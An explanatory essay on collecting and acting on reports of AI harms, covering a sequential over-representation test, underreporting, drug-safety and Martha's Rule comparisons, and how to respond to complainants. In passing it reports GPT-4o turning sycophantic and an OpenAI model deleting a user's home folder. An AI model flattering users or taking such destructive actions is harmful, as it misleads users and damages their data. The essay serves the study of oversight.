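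In one hypothetical example, a hospital collects reports about an AI scribe from clinicians and patients, along with the scribe's text and the clinicians' edits. Each clinician sees only a few bad notes, but together the reports might reveal that the scribe keeps making errors in visits about pregnancy complications. The hospital would then tell the supplier about the problem and give its maternity staff temporary rules for using the scribe.

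The administrator could also be the developer or an outside body. A developer can look up extra data and fix the system, but it can ignore the results or keep them private. An outside body can publish what it finds or help bring a lawsuit, but it has little access to the system and often depends on short-term funding.

Catalogues of news events, such as the AI Incident Database, rarely hold many accounts of the same system. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of public reports about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), warns that its selected cases do not show how often agents fail in real use. Such a catalogue can still improve testing. Comparing the registry with InjecAgent, a set of tests in which someone attacks an agent, showed that attack-only tests leave out failures that involve no attacker.

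Handling complaints one at a time also leaves patterns unexamined. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the bureau's complaint database, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing it as a whole. Officials who run VAERS, the US database of suspected vaccine side effects, instead look for side effects that people report unusually often.

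People sometimes find these patterns informally through social media, as they did when GPT-4o became sycophantic and users' posts about it spread. At about the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises that seemed to involve ChatGPT, but OpenAI took no comparable public action. Dai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because Reddit threads and press features present individual stories, which are weaker evidence that a system has a general fault. They acknowledge that this problem was also harder to fix than the sycophancy, which OpenAI could undo by restoring the old model.

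### The over-representation test

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical method for finding groups that a system harms disproportionately. The method divides each group's share of the reports by its share of the people who use the system or are subject to it, which gives the group's over-representation ratio. If women over 65 are 10% of a clinic's patients and send 20% of the reports about its AI scribe, their ratio is 2.

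A ratio based on a handful of reports could be high by chance, so the analyst chooses a threshold, β, and tests whether the true ratio exceeds it. The null hypothesis is that *s* is no greater than β × *p*, where *s* is the share of reports the group would send in the long run and *p* is its share of users. The analyst raises an alarm when the reports provide strong evidence against this hypothesis.

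Reports arrive one by one, and an analyst will want to check for a pattern after each one. Repeating an ordinary significance test in this way makes a false alarm more likely. A test with a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once has roughly a 19% chance when used ten times as the data accumulate. Dai and colleagues describe three versions of a test that allows for repeated checks. They think one version, which works like a series of bets, best balances speed with finding badly harmed groups.

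Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the next report will come from the group. The size of the bet is λ, between 0 and 1. After each report, his money changes as follows:

- If the report comes from the group, multiply his money by 1 + λ(1 − β*p*).
- If it comes from anyone else, multiply his money by 1 − λβ*p*.

Suppose *p* is 10%, β is 2 and λ is 1. A report from the group multiplies his money by 1.8, and any other report multiplies it by 0.8. If the group sends 20% of reports, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1, so he can expect no gain. If the group sends half the reports, his money typically grows by about 20% per report and reaches $290 after about 31 reports.

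Ville's inequality shows that a gambler whose bets are fair or unfavourable has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever turning $1 into $290. The analyst can therefore check the gambler's total after every report and raise the alarm as soon as it reaches $290.

The target is $290 because this analyst is testing 29 groups. If each test had a 10% chance of a false alarm and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 95%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 10% by the number of groups, which leaves each group 0.1/29, or 1 in 290. The correction costs little, because the gambler's money grows exponentially when the group really is over-represented. In the example, he would need about 13 reports if he were testing one group, 31 for 29 groups and 39 for 115. (The real procedure starts with λ at zero and adjusts it after each report, so it takes somewhat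 longer.)

The test is slower to detect harm to small groups. Suppose a group makes up 1% of users and sends 5% of reports, so it is over-represented five times, like the group in the example. The test would need about 380 reports to raise an alarm, instead of 31. But only about 19 of those would come from the small group, close to the 16 or so that came from the larger one. An analyst studying a small minority can therefore speed up detection more by helping its members to report than by collecting reports from everyone else.

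### From over-representation to harm

A group can send many reports because the system harms it often or because its members report readily. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, the number of reports divided by the number of harms. The number of reports includes mistaken ones, so a group that sends many mistaken reports will have a high ratio.

By Bayes' rule, the over-representation ratio equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate:

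P(group | report) / P(group) = P(report | group) / P(report)

Each reporting rate is a harm rate multiplied by a report-to-incidence ratio. Substituting these on the right-hand side gives

over-representation ratio = (group's harm rate / average harm rate) × (group's report-to-incidence ratio / average report-to-incidence ratio)

The first factor on the right is the group's relative risk, and the second is its relative report-to-incidence ratio. Therefore

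**relative risk = over-representation ratio / relative report-to-incidence ratio**

An analyst seldom knows a group's relative report-to-incidence ratio (its reports per harm, compared with the average) but may be able to defend an upper limit on it. Dai and colleagues give the example of a group whose share of reports is at least 1.75 times its share of users. If no group sends more than 1.25 times the average number of reports per harm, this group's relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. The analyst can then conclude, without measuring harm directly, that the group's members suffer harm at least 40% more often than average.

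### How silence can hide the worst-affected group

An upper limit on reporting protects against false alarms from groups that report a lot, but it doesn't help when a group reports too little.

| | The group | Everyone else | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| People harmed | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Reports | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Reports per harm | 5% | 24% | 20% |

The group is 10% of users but sends 5% of the reports, so its over-representation ratio is 0.5. Its members send a quarter as many reports per harm as the average user (5% against 20%). Their relative risk is therefore 0.5 / 0.25 = 2, meaning they suffer twice the average harm. An administrator who looked only at the reports might think the system worked unusually well for them.

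With β at 1 or above, the test is very unlikely ever to flag this group. More reports would only make the analyst surer that the group is under-represented. The lack of an alarm is therefore evidence of safety only if the analyst has a *lower* limit on how readily the group reports.

Something close to this happened in a US fraud case. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, compared complaints with companies' own customer records in nine cases of alleged fraud. One company, Platinum, had taken money from people who applied for payday loans. In areas where most residents were Black, the rate of victims was 2.85 times the national average (the relative risk), but the rate of complaints was only 1.42 times the average (the over-representation ratio). Victims in these areas therefore complained at about half the average rate (1.42 / 2.85). A test with β at 1.5 would probably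 never have flagged these areas.

Majority-Black areas had fewer complaints per victim than average in eight of the nine cases. Raval compared areas rather than individuals, and deciding to complain about a fraud may differ from deciding to report an AI system. Still, Raval could count the victims in each area, which very few people who run reporting channels can do.

Without such a count, a low share of reports is ambiguous. *Observed Versus Expected Distribution of Patient Self-Reported Race and Ethnicity* examined 2,405 incident reports about obstetric and gynaecological patients at one US hospital. Asian patients were the subject of 4.3% of the reports, against an expected 5.5%. They may have had safer care, or staff may have been less likely to record what went wrong. The second explanation is at least plausible, because *A Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Negative Patient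 Descriptors* cites research in which staff were more likely to report harm to white patients than to Black patients.

### A test on vaccine reports

Dai and colleagues tried their method on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers have since established that the vaccines raised the risk mainly for young men. The team divided people by age and sex into 29 groups, allowed a 10% chance of any false alarm, and fed in the reports in the order they arrived.

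With β at 2, the betting-style test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports from all groups, which corresponds to 23 March 2021. It flagged boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. With β at 3, it flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 80 reports, on 5 April. An analyst can validly rerun the test on the same reports with a higher β, and so can start low and then find out how strong the over-representation is.

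The order of the reports might have been lucky, so the team also shuffled them 100 times. The betting-style test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the shuffles.

Dai and colleagues had the benefit of hindsight, since they looked only at myocarditis, which they already knew to be the right side effect. They suggest that an official might have chosen it in early 2021 because doctors were publishing individual cases. That is reasonable, but it means the test would have identified the group at risk after someone else had noticed the danger.

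An official with no such clue would have had to test many side effects. With 1,000 of them and 29 groups for each, the gambler's target would rise from $290 to $290,000. If his money grew at a steady rate, reaching that target would take about 2.2 times as many reports, which is a manageable increase. Defining 1,000 side effects in advance and sorting every report correctly would probably be harder than gathering the extra reports.

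The team also had to choose β. It assumed that no group would send mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate for the whole population. If so, a ratio above 2 means that some of the group's reports reflect real harm. Concluding that young men had twice the average risk would require the separate assumption about reports per harm.

The groups' shares were also estimates. The vaccination data gave separate totals for age and sex, so the team estimated the share of vaccinated people who were, for instance, men aged 18 to 29 by multiplying the share who were men by the share aged 18 to 29. This is accurate only if the proportion of men was about the same at every age. The shares must also have changed during the rollout, as younger people became eligible.

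### A test on mortgage refusals

The second trial used real loan decisions but simulated reports. In 2021, The Markup found racial disparities in US mortgage approvals that persisted after it controlled for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues took 2019 data on about 183,000 applicants at three large lenders and formed 115 groups by race, sex and age. They counted a refusal as a harm if the applicant's debts were low relative to income. Some of these refusals may have been justified for other reasons, such as a poor credit history.

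No one had collected reports from these applicants, so the team simulated three patterns of reporting. In the first, applicants with healthier finances were more likely to report a refusal. In the second, every refused applicant reported it. In the third, applicants with worse finances were more likely to report, so many reports came from people who had not suffered the harm in question. The table gives averages for the betting-style test over 100 random orderings.

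| Who reports most readily | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the first group flagged | Reports before an alarm, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of the first group flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone equally | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

The test found groups that actually suffered more harm, even when most reports came from the wrong people. But with β raised from 1.2 to 1.8, it needed about 26 times as many reports in the first pattern, and one of the 100 runs still raised no alarm within 40,000 reports. Starting with a low β is therefore sensible, as long as the first alarm leads to an investigation and not straight to an accusation.

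The results were better than the theory guarantees. In the third pattern, one group sent 2.7 times as many reports per harm as the average. To be sure that every flagged group had a relative risk of at least 1.2, an analyst would have needed a β of 1.2 × 2.7 = 3.24, well above any value the team tried. The test worked anyway, presumably because groups with many refusals of any kind also had many refusals despite healthy finances, a link that may not hold in another setting.

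The simulation also left out the hardest problem, which arises when a group suffers more and reports less, as in the Platinum case. It made an applicant's chance of reporting depend on finances and never directly on race. The trial therefore indicates how the method performs when some reports are mistaken, but not when a harmed group underreports.

### Choosing a denominator

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, people may be detecting or reporting more harms, or use may have doubled. Regulators can compare self-driving cars by crashes per million miles, but most AI systems have no agreed measure of use equivalent to miles driven.

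For healthcare, Santoro describes three possible denominators: every output the AI system produces, every clinical decision in which a clinician responds to its recommendation, and every patient encounter in which it is active. The choice can change which system has the higher rate of reported harm. Suppose two hospitals each have 10,000 encounters. Hospital A's system produces 2 million outputs and has 60 reported harms, while hospital B's produces 500,000 outputs and has 30. A's rate is twice B's per encounter but half B's per output.

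For someone interested in patients, it makes more sense to count encounters or decisions than outputs, because many outputs are never seen by anyone. Santoro notes that most health records don't yet flag which decisions AI informed, though better logging could fix this.

The over-representation test avoids part of this problem because it requires only each group's share of uses, not the total number. A hospital usually knows its patients' ages and may know their ethnicity. A chatbot's developer may know neither, and would have to estimate the shares from a survey of its users. Errors in those shares distort the ratio. If a group is 5% of users but the developer estimates 10%, its over-representation ratio will look half as large as it is.

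Groups can also be non-demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping people by the batch of a medicine they received, to detect faulty manufacturing. A developer could do the same with software versions or types of server, using its logs to find each one's share of use. Users rarely know which server handled a request, so they have little reason to report one server's failures more readily than another's. The over-representation ratio should then be close to the relative risk. This kind of test would suit a fault like the one that sent some of Claude's requests to the wrong servers.

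How readily people report can also change over time. *Reporting of drug induced depression and fatal and non-fatal suicidal behaviour*, a British study, used prescribing data as its denominator to account for differences in how widely drugs were used. But it warns that safety alerts and bad publicity prompt people to report. A sudden rise in one group's reports may therefore follow a news story rather than a new fault, so the analyst should check the dates.

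### Estimating how much goes unreported

To correct for silence, an analyst has to find out about harms from somewhere other than the reports.

Surveys are the simplest source. A developer can ask a random sample of users whether the system recently failed them and whether they told anyone. People forget, and those who answer may differ from those who don't, but the sample includes people who never reported a failure.

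*Linked records* don't depend on anyone's memory. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a report by the US health department's inspector general, started with harms that an earlier review had identified among Medicare patients. The inspectors then asked hospitals whether their own systems had recorded them. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 154 hospitals answered about 266 harms. The hospitals' systems had missed 49% of these and another 16% were unclear, so the capture rate was between 35% and 51%. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harms. An analyst using such a study to correct for missing reports would need the capture rate for each group of patients, not just the overall rate.

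The third option is *sampled follow-up*, in which staff contact a random selection of people whether or not they reported anything. In the example with 10,000 users, suppose staff phone 200 members of the quiet group and 200 other users. They would find about 20 harmed people in the first sample and nine in the second, which is enough to suspect that the quiet group is worse off, even though it sent only five reports.

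The calls can also be used to roughly estimate the group's report-to-incidence ratio. If 20 of 200 people suffered harm, about 100 of the group's 1,000 members did, so five reports give a ratio of 5%. With a sample this small, the true number of harms could easily be anywhere from 60 to 140. Surveys and phone calls also miss harms that people can't perceive, such as a risk score that wrongly excludes them from extra care, so finding those harms requires records.

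An analyst can use the ratios to give more weight to reports from groups that underreport. Raval estimated that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from the median area. He applied such weights to all complaints in a national database in 2015. Heavily Black areas had complained only slightly more than areas with few Black residents, but after weighting, their estimated rate of victims was more than three times as high. This method assumes that people complain about other problems as they did in his nine cases.

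Weighting also magnifies mistakes. If a group reports 5% of its harms, each report counts as 20, so one mistaken report adds 20 harms that never happened. If a group sends no reports, weighting can't correct for the harms it left out. For the groups that report least, money is better spent on follow-up calls than on better weights.

### What patients added to drug safety reports

Drug regulators have combined reports from professionals and the public for years, so their records can show what the public contributes. Britain's Yellow Card Scheme has taken reports of suspected side effects from health professionals since 1964 and from patients since October 2005. In *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*, Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011) analysed 5,180 reports from patients and 20,949 from professionals, all from the first two years of patient reporting.

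Of the drug and reaction combinations reported, only 10.6% came from both patients and professionals. Patients wrote more, with a median of 45 words against 15, and 47% of them described the effect on the patient's life, compared with 12% of professionals. Reports from the two groups were about equally likely to contain a reaction that the regulator classed as serious (58% for patients and 59% for professionals).

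Avery and colleagues then looked for statistical signals, which are combinations of a drug and a reaction that people report disproportionately often compared with the rest of the database. Combining the two sets produced 508 signals that neither set had produced alone. But 186 signals from the professionals' reports disappeared, because adding reports changes the baseline for judging each combination. Analysts with both kinds of report should therefore analyse them separately as well as together.

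A statistical signal is only a reason to look further, and Avery and colleagues didn't track whether any of the new signals led to a warning or a change in prescribing. More useful evidence on this point comes from Lareb, the Dutch drug safety centre. Its paper *The contribution of direct patient reported ADRs to drug safety signals* covers 150 safety signals that the centre identified between 2010 and 2015. Patients had sent 26% of the reports behind those signals. Patient reports were especially important for psychiatric side effects and for problems after a switch to a generic version of a drug.

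Almost 4% of professionals' reports contributed to a signal, compared with 2% of patients' reports and 0.2% of reports from the companies that market the drugs. A regulator with time to read only a few reports might reasonably start with those from professionals, but it would lose about a quarter of the evidence if it ignored the rest.

Patients in the British study took a median of 104 days to report, compared with 28 for professionals, although more than 60% of patients' reports lacked information on timing. But *A patient-centred web-based adverse drug reaction reporting system* cites a 1996 study in which patients' reports could reveal new side effects sooner than doctors' reports. Both findings can be right, since a patient may take months to report something that her doctor never reports.

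Letting patients submit reports didn't end under-reporting. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* repeats an estimate that only 10% of serious side effects in the UK are reported. In a survey for Avery's study, 8.5% of 2,028 British adults had heard of the Yellow Card Scheme.

### When one report is enough

Statistics are a poor guide to rare and grave harms. In the betting-style test, a single report can never quite double the gambler's money. With 29 groups and a 10% limit on false alarms, he therefore needs at least nine reports to reach the $290 that raises an alarm. If each report were about a different death, at least nine people would have died by then.

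Dai and colleagues accept that not every problem is statistical. A single report justifies an immediate investigation if the harm would be grave and could happen again while the analyst waited for more reports. A single report can also prove a fault if investigators can confirm that the system did something it should never do. When OpenAI's model deleted a user's home folder, or when scheduling software attached a request to the wrong patient, nobody needed to know whether the victim's group was over-represented. Copies of the same software share the fault, so other people in the same circumstances are at risk. The analyst needs more reports only to estimate how common the fault is and whom it affects most, and she can do that while engineers work on the cause.

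## Deciding, acting and answering the person who reported

A credible report, like a statistical alarm, is a reason to look further. Someone then has to find out what happened, decide whether to warn people or switch the system off, and tell the person who reported the problem the result. The organisation best placed to find a fault may be unable to fix it or unwilling to admit it.

### Who can investigate

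| Investigator | Access to logs | Power to change the system | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Full access to its own software's logs, but it seldom knows what happened to the person afterwards | Can repair or withdraw the system everywhere | Weak, because it is judging its own product |
| Deployer, such as a hospital | Has its own patient and staff records, but often needs the developer for the rest | Can usually change local settings or stop using the system | Partial, because it chose the system and may have to defend that choice |
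| Outside body, such as a regulator, ombudsman or arbitrator | Sees what the law, a contract or goodwill allows | Some regulators can order changes, while other bodies can only recommend them | Usually the strongest |

Logs can settle many disputes, but whoever holds them may choose what to show. Xiao, Zou and colleagues describe in *What Comes After Harm?* how Tesla, when sued over a crash involving its autonomous driving system, published vehicle logs to suggest the driver was at fault. The logs may have been accurate, but Tesla, as the defendant, had an interest in what they showed. An independent investigator would want the whole log and some assurance that nobody had edited it.

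Organisations can also fail to recognise their errors when they have access to the evidence. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Broken trust* reviews NHS cases in which patients suffered serious avoidable harm. Where the ombudsman found that errors had led to a death, the hospital trust had never reached that conclusion itself, although it had access to the same evidence. In most of these cases the trust had not carried out a serious incident investigation. One trust that did investigate took statements from the nurses but never interviewed the doctor who had failed to come when they bleeped him.

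These cases show that an organisation can hold the relevant records and still miss, or not accept, what they contain. They can't show how often hospitals do this, because the ombudsman is the last stage for NHS complaints, and a family whose hospital had admitted the error would have less reason to go that far.

Outsiders can expose problems with a system but may lack the power to get it fixed or withdrawn. The news organisation ProPublica exposed problems with an analytics system that the consultancy McKinsey had supplied to the Rikers Island jail, but the jail kept using it. Regulators have more power. Xiao and colleagues found that legal cases brought by regulators were far more likely to have concrete consequences than those brought by private parties.

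It therefore makes sense for the developer to preserve the logs and hand them over, the deployer to find out what happened to the person, and someone independent of both to set the questions and write the conclusion. A hospital can't easily arrange this after an incident, so it should put the terms in the purchase contract, including how long the supplier keeps logs and who may switch the system off. HCA both develops and deploys Timpani, so only an outsider, such as an arbitrator, would be independent. The arbitrator would need the software's draft schedules as well as the final rosters to tell whether the software or a manager had created a bad shift.

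### How sure to be before acting

An investigation can take weeks, and people go on using the system in the meantime. Decision theory offers a rule for acting before the result is in. Let *p* be the probability that the fault exists, C1 the cost of acting needlessly and C2 the cost of ignoring a real fault. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, and not acting has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Acting is therefore better when

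***p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)**

In the earlier example of combining reports with a test, the probability of a fault was 11% after one report, 42% after two, and 78% after three reports and a passed test. Those probabilities and the cost ratios in this table are invented.

| Action | C1 to C2 | Act above | One report (11%) | Two reports (42%) | Three reports and a passed test (78%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
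| Warn users | 1 to 9 | 10% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suspend the riskiest uses | 1 to 1 | 50% | No | No | Yes |
| Withdraw the system | 3 to 1 | 75% | No | No | Yes |

A warning does little harm, so a fairly small chance of a fault justifies one. Withdrawal requires much better evidence because it takes a useful system away from everyone.

C2 is a net loss. Suppose a system gives its users 3 units of benefit a month and, if it is faulty, also does 4 units of harm. Withdrawing a sound system loses 3 units of benefit. Keeping a faulty one does 4 units of harm but preserves the 3 units of benefit, for a net loss of 1. This is one way to get a ratio of 3 to 1. Now suppose that a warning issued after the first report has already prevented a tenth of the harm. The remaining harm is 3.6 units, so C2 falls to 0.6 and the threshold for withdrawal rises to 3 / 3.6, or 83%. A 78% probability of a fault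 would no longer be enough to justify withdrawal. Whoever makes the decision should therefore recalculate the threshold after each measure taken.

The margins in the table are also narrow. The example assumed that each report was six times as likely if the fault existed. If the true factor were five, the probability would be 9% after one report and 68% after three and a passed test, and neither the warning nor the withdrawal would be justified. When a case is this close, it is often best to make a quick check, such as a phone call or a search of the logs. But a real fault keeps doing harm during the check. A developer could reasonably spend a day looking into a report of clumsy prose, but should probably suspend a feature that may be deleting people's files before investigating.

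### Who should set the costs

The rule works only if someone puts a value on each kind of harm. A developer notices the sales it would lose by withdrawing a product, but an injury to a patient in someone else's hospital may never appear in the developer's accounts.

Suppose the developer sets the weights and gives harm to patients a tenth of the weight it should have. The ratio for a warning changes from 1:9 to 1:0.9, and the threshold rises from 10% to 53%. In the example, it would then take three reports from patients to trigger a warning that one should have triggered, even though nobody disbelieved them. An assessor could believe a reporter completely and still do nothing because he thinks harm to people like her matters less. Asking the four questions about a discount would not reveal this, because they concern belief.

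Needless action also harms people. Someone who can't hear may depend on AI captions, and withdrawing them would harm her even if other users hardly noticed. A panel made up only of people the system had harmed might overlook her, just as a panel of managers might overlook the people it had harmed.

The people who would suffer each harm, including patients, frontline staff and those who depend on the system, should therefore help to decide how much weight it gets. Engineers can explain what a withdrawal would involve, but they have no special knowledge of how bad a missed diagnosis is. The panel should agree its ratios before any report arrives, when nobody knows whose product or injury is at stake, and publish them. For grave harms, a regulator could set a threshold that no developer may exceed.

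### Martha's Rule

Hospitals in England already have a scheme that gives worried relatives a prompt response before anyone has confirmed that they are right. Martha Mills was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a fall from her bicycle. She developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021, after her parents had raised concerns several times. A coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

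NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) describes the scheme's three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse, and act on the answers in a structured way. Any member of staff who thinks a patient is deteriorating and can't get a response can ask a different team for a review. Patients and families can call for the same review at any hour. The caller can't dictate the treatment, so a mistaken call wastes some of the reviewers' time but does little other harm.

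The scheme has grown quickly. According to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), people made more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, including a record 1,678 in July. The NHS plans to extend the scheme to every emergency department by March 2028. In a pilot at seven trusts, emergency departments received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff.

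More detailed figures, which run to March 2026, cover 13,481 calls. Reviewers judged that 4,336 of them (32%) concerned acute deterioration. Of these, 574 led to a transfer or a specialist referral and 1,930 to another change in treatment, such as a scan or antibiotics. The remaining 1,832 led only to documented advice.

Staff calls concerned deterioration 60% of the time, compared with 29% for calls from families and 20% for calls from patients. But families and patients made 73% of all the calls that concerned deterioration, so the hospital should not listen only to staff. Many of the other calls were also about real problems. Reviewers classed 3,340 of them as clinical concerns, including late medicines and delayed tests.

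NHS England also compared the calls with early warning scores, which combine measurements such as heart rate and temperature to identify patients who are getting worse. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff recorded a score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81% of these, the score would not have triggered a review. Yet reviewers transferred the patient or changed the treatment in 69% of those low-score cases.

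This is encouraging, but the 81% doesn't mean that the scores miss four in five deteriorating patients. Families have less reason to call when a score is high, because staff should already have asked for help. Callers would therefore tend to be worried about patients with unremarkable scores even if families were no better than the scores at spotting trouble. Calls and scores also seem to work well together, since reviewers transferred the patient or changed the treatment 82% of the time when the score would have triggered a review as well.

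The figures can't prove that the scheme saves lives. Nobody has compared these patients with similar ones whose families had no number to call. Some would have had the same treatment a few hours later, and a change in treatment may not help. The figures also don't count patients who deteriorated without anyone calling. The Independent's *The ‘life-saving’ impact Martha’s Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026) describes 534 earlier transfers and referrals as "life-saving interventions", which is too generous. Of the 574 recorded by March, 200 were moves to intensive or high-dependency care, and 203 were referrals to a specialist or moves to a specialist ward.

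The NIHR Policy Research Unit in Quality, Safety and Outcomes of Health and Social Care's *Martha’s Rule in Action* (2026) describes an early evaluation of how three trusts introduced the scheme. A larger, three-year study will provide better evidence, covering deaths, intensive care admissions, staff workload and unintended consequences across England. Its outline, the NIHR Patient Safety Research Collaborations' *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, lists among the unanswered questions whether the rule reduces deterioration in all groups of patients.

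The threshold rule helps explain why the NHS could reasonably start before it had those answers. Only about 4% of all calls led to a transfer or specialist referral. Even if the aim were only to catch those cases, reviewing every call would be worthwhile as long as missing one was at least 22 times as bad as a needless review, which it surely is when the patient needs intensive care.

A hospital could set up a similar safeguard for its use of AI. A nurse who thought that acting on an alert was about to cause harm, or a patient refused pain relief because of a risk score, could call a clinician from another team with the authority to override the software. Adam Hart, the nurse who objected to giving a patient a large dose of fluid, got that kind of review only because a physician stepped in.

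### Does acting on reports reward the loudest?

A developer that responds to reports may end up serving the people who find it easiest to report. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort partly because some users complained about long waits, and other users then got worse answers. A developer's attention is also limited, so a trivial complaint from a persistent person can delay a serious one from someone who complained only once.

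An anonymous outreach nurse describes this problem in Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026). The nurse's hospital had run a service similar to Martha's Rule for six years, and for many of those years it received five to ten calls a month, mostly from people with a real worry about a patient. As more people have heard of Martha's Rule, more have called about complaints, waiting times and other matters outside its scope. The nurse wants the NHS to explain what the line is for, give people somewhere else to take other concerns, and support the staff who handle difficult calls. This is one person's account of one trust, but the proposal is sensible, because people who can't get an answer elsewhere will call any line that is answered.

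National data on who benefits are mixed. The Independent reports that 32% of 2,047 people surveyed knew about the escalation process, and that people with higher education were four times as likely to know. Yet patients from the most deprived fifth of areas were overrepresented in the deterioration calls, accounting for 25.8% of calls and 21.3% of hospital care episodes. Patients from the least deprived fifth accounted for 14.5% of calls and 18.2% of episodes. But poorer patients may deteriorate more often, so they could still be calling less than they need to.

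The daily question is probably the scheme's best protection for quiet patients, because staff put it to people who would never call for help themselves. Staff had asked it in 1,854 of the deterioration cases recorded since June 2025, and it prompted the call in 448 of them. Reviewers transferred the patient or changed the treatment in 80% of those 448, compared with 71% of the cases in which staff had asked the question but something else prompted the call. A regular survey could protect quiet users of an AI system in the same way.

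A report should be enough to prompt a check, but any change to the system should depend on what the check finds. Repeating a complaint shouldn't move it up the queue unless the reporter adds something new. Assessors should count separate events instead of messages. The threshold rule does this if they calculate the probability properly. In the earlier example, one original report and two from people who had seen it go viral gave a probability of about 20%, which would justify a warning but not a withdrawal. Before changing a default setting, the developer should find out how the change would affect people who never complained.

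Ignoring reports wouldn't be neutral either, because the developer would then decide which faults to fix first by its own choice of metrics.

### What usually follows a documented AI harm

Xiao and colleagues examined what happened after 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, a public collection of AI controversies that volunteers compile mainly from the news. They developed categories of response from a sample of 200 incidents, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to search the summaries and linked articles for each category.

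| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
| Legal action begun | 176 | 17% |
| Content removed or product recalled | 121 | 11% |
| Fine, dismissal or other penalty | 114 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Public outcry | 95 | 9% |
| Change in law or policy | 79 | 7% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
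| Product or feature discontinued | 47 | 4% |

Regulators and other government bodies took part in 220 of the investigations, the media in 77 and AI companies in 72. Even when a company investigates, the public may not learn the result. The head of Figma, a design software company, ordered an internal review of an AI feature suspected of copying existing designs, but the company never fully disclosed the findings.

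The figures support Xiao and colleagues' main conclusion that companies talk about harm far more often than they visibly repair it. A public statement might be an apology or a denial, so the 51% overstates how often anyone accepted responsibility. It is also weak evidence of whether the company answered the person harmed.

The lower figures are less certain. A company can fix a fault or compensate someone without a journalist hearing about it. Some incidents may have been too recent for a lawsuit to finish, and a misuse such as a faked photograph may not call for a redesign. The language model also made mistakes, agreeing with human coders on 87% of its decisions about responses. Even a low false positive rate can distort the count of a rare response. If the model had wrongly found a discontinued product in 5% of the incidents without one, it would have produced about 50 false cases, more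 than the 47 it reported.

### What a good answer contains

A poor answer can hurt someone whom the original failure has already harmed. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman uses the term *compounded harm* for the further distress people suffer when an organisation responds to an incident in a closed or defensive way. Its casework suggests six causes: dishonesty about what went wrong, too little help with the process, poor investigations, slow or unkind replies, inadequate apologies, and a failure to learn.

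In one case, a baby died after staff were too slow to give him antibiotics, and his parents waited seven weeks for important details. When they briefly left a meeting that was being recorded, staff discussed deleting the recording. In another case, a doctor phoned a dead man's brother and said the man would have died anyway and there was no point in carrying on. The ombudsman chose cases with serious failings, so they don't represent ordinary complaints, but they show that the reply to a complaint can cause further harm.

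In the earlier case of the woman whose AI-written medical note wrongly said that she had chest pain, the clinic should write to her before it finishes investigating. England's duty of candour, which requires health providers to be open after serious incidents, is a useful model. Staff tell the person what has happened, apologise, explain what they know so far and what they will look into next, and then put it in writing. In its first letter, the clinic could confirm that it has flagged the note as disputed and asked the supplier to keep the recording.

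The final answer should begin with what the investigators found, in enough detail for the person who reported the problem to check it. "We listened to the recording. You answered no, and the software missed the word" is much better than "We have reviewed your concerns". If the investigators couldn't establish something, or disagreed about it, they should say so. The ombudsman criticises a trust for not telling the family that it had received conflicting opinions on whether a delayed operation caused avoidable harm.

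An apology should name the failure and its effect on the person who reported it. Advocates told the ombudsman that they often see letters saying "I'm sorry if you felt that…", which apologises for the reader's reaction. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the NHS, says in its guidance that an apology is not an admission of liability, so fear of a lawsuit is a weak excuse for not apologising.

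The clinic should then tell her *what changed*, both for her and for other people. It might have corrected her note, cancelled the heart test and told everyone who received the error. It should also explain what it has done about other patients' notes, because in the ombudsman's research on why people complain, 93% said that sparing others the same problem was important or very important to them. The letter should give a date for checking that the repair worked. One trust drew up new procedures after a death but did not plan to audit them, so it would not have known if they had failed.

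If the clinic rejects part of her report, it should say which part and why. If the recording proves the error but the investigators find no sign of the mix-up she suspected, the clinic should tell her both in its letter. If nobody could check a claim, the clinic should say that too.

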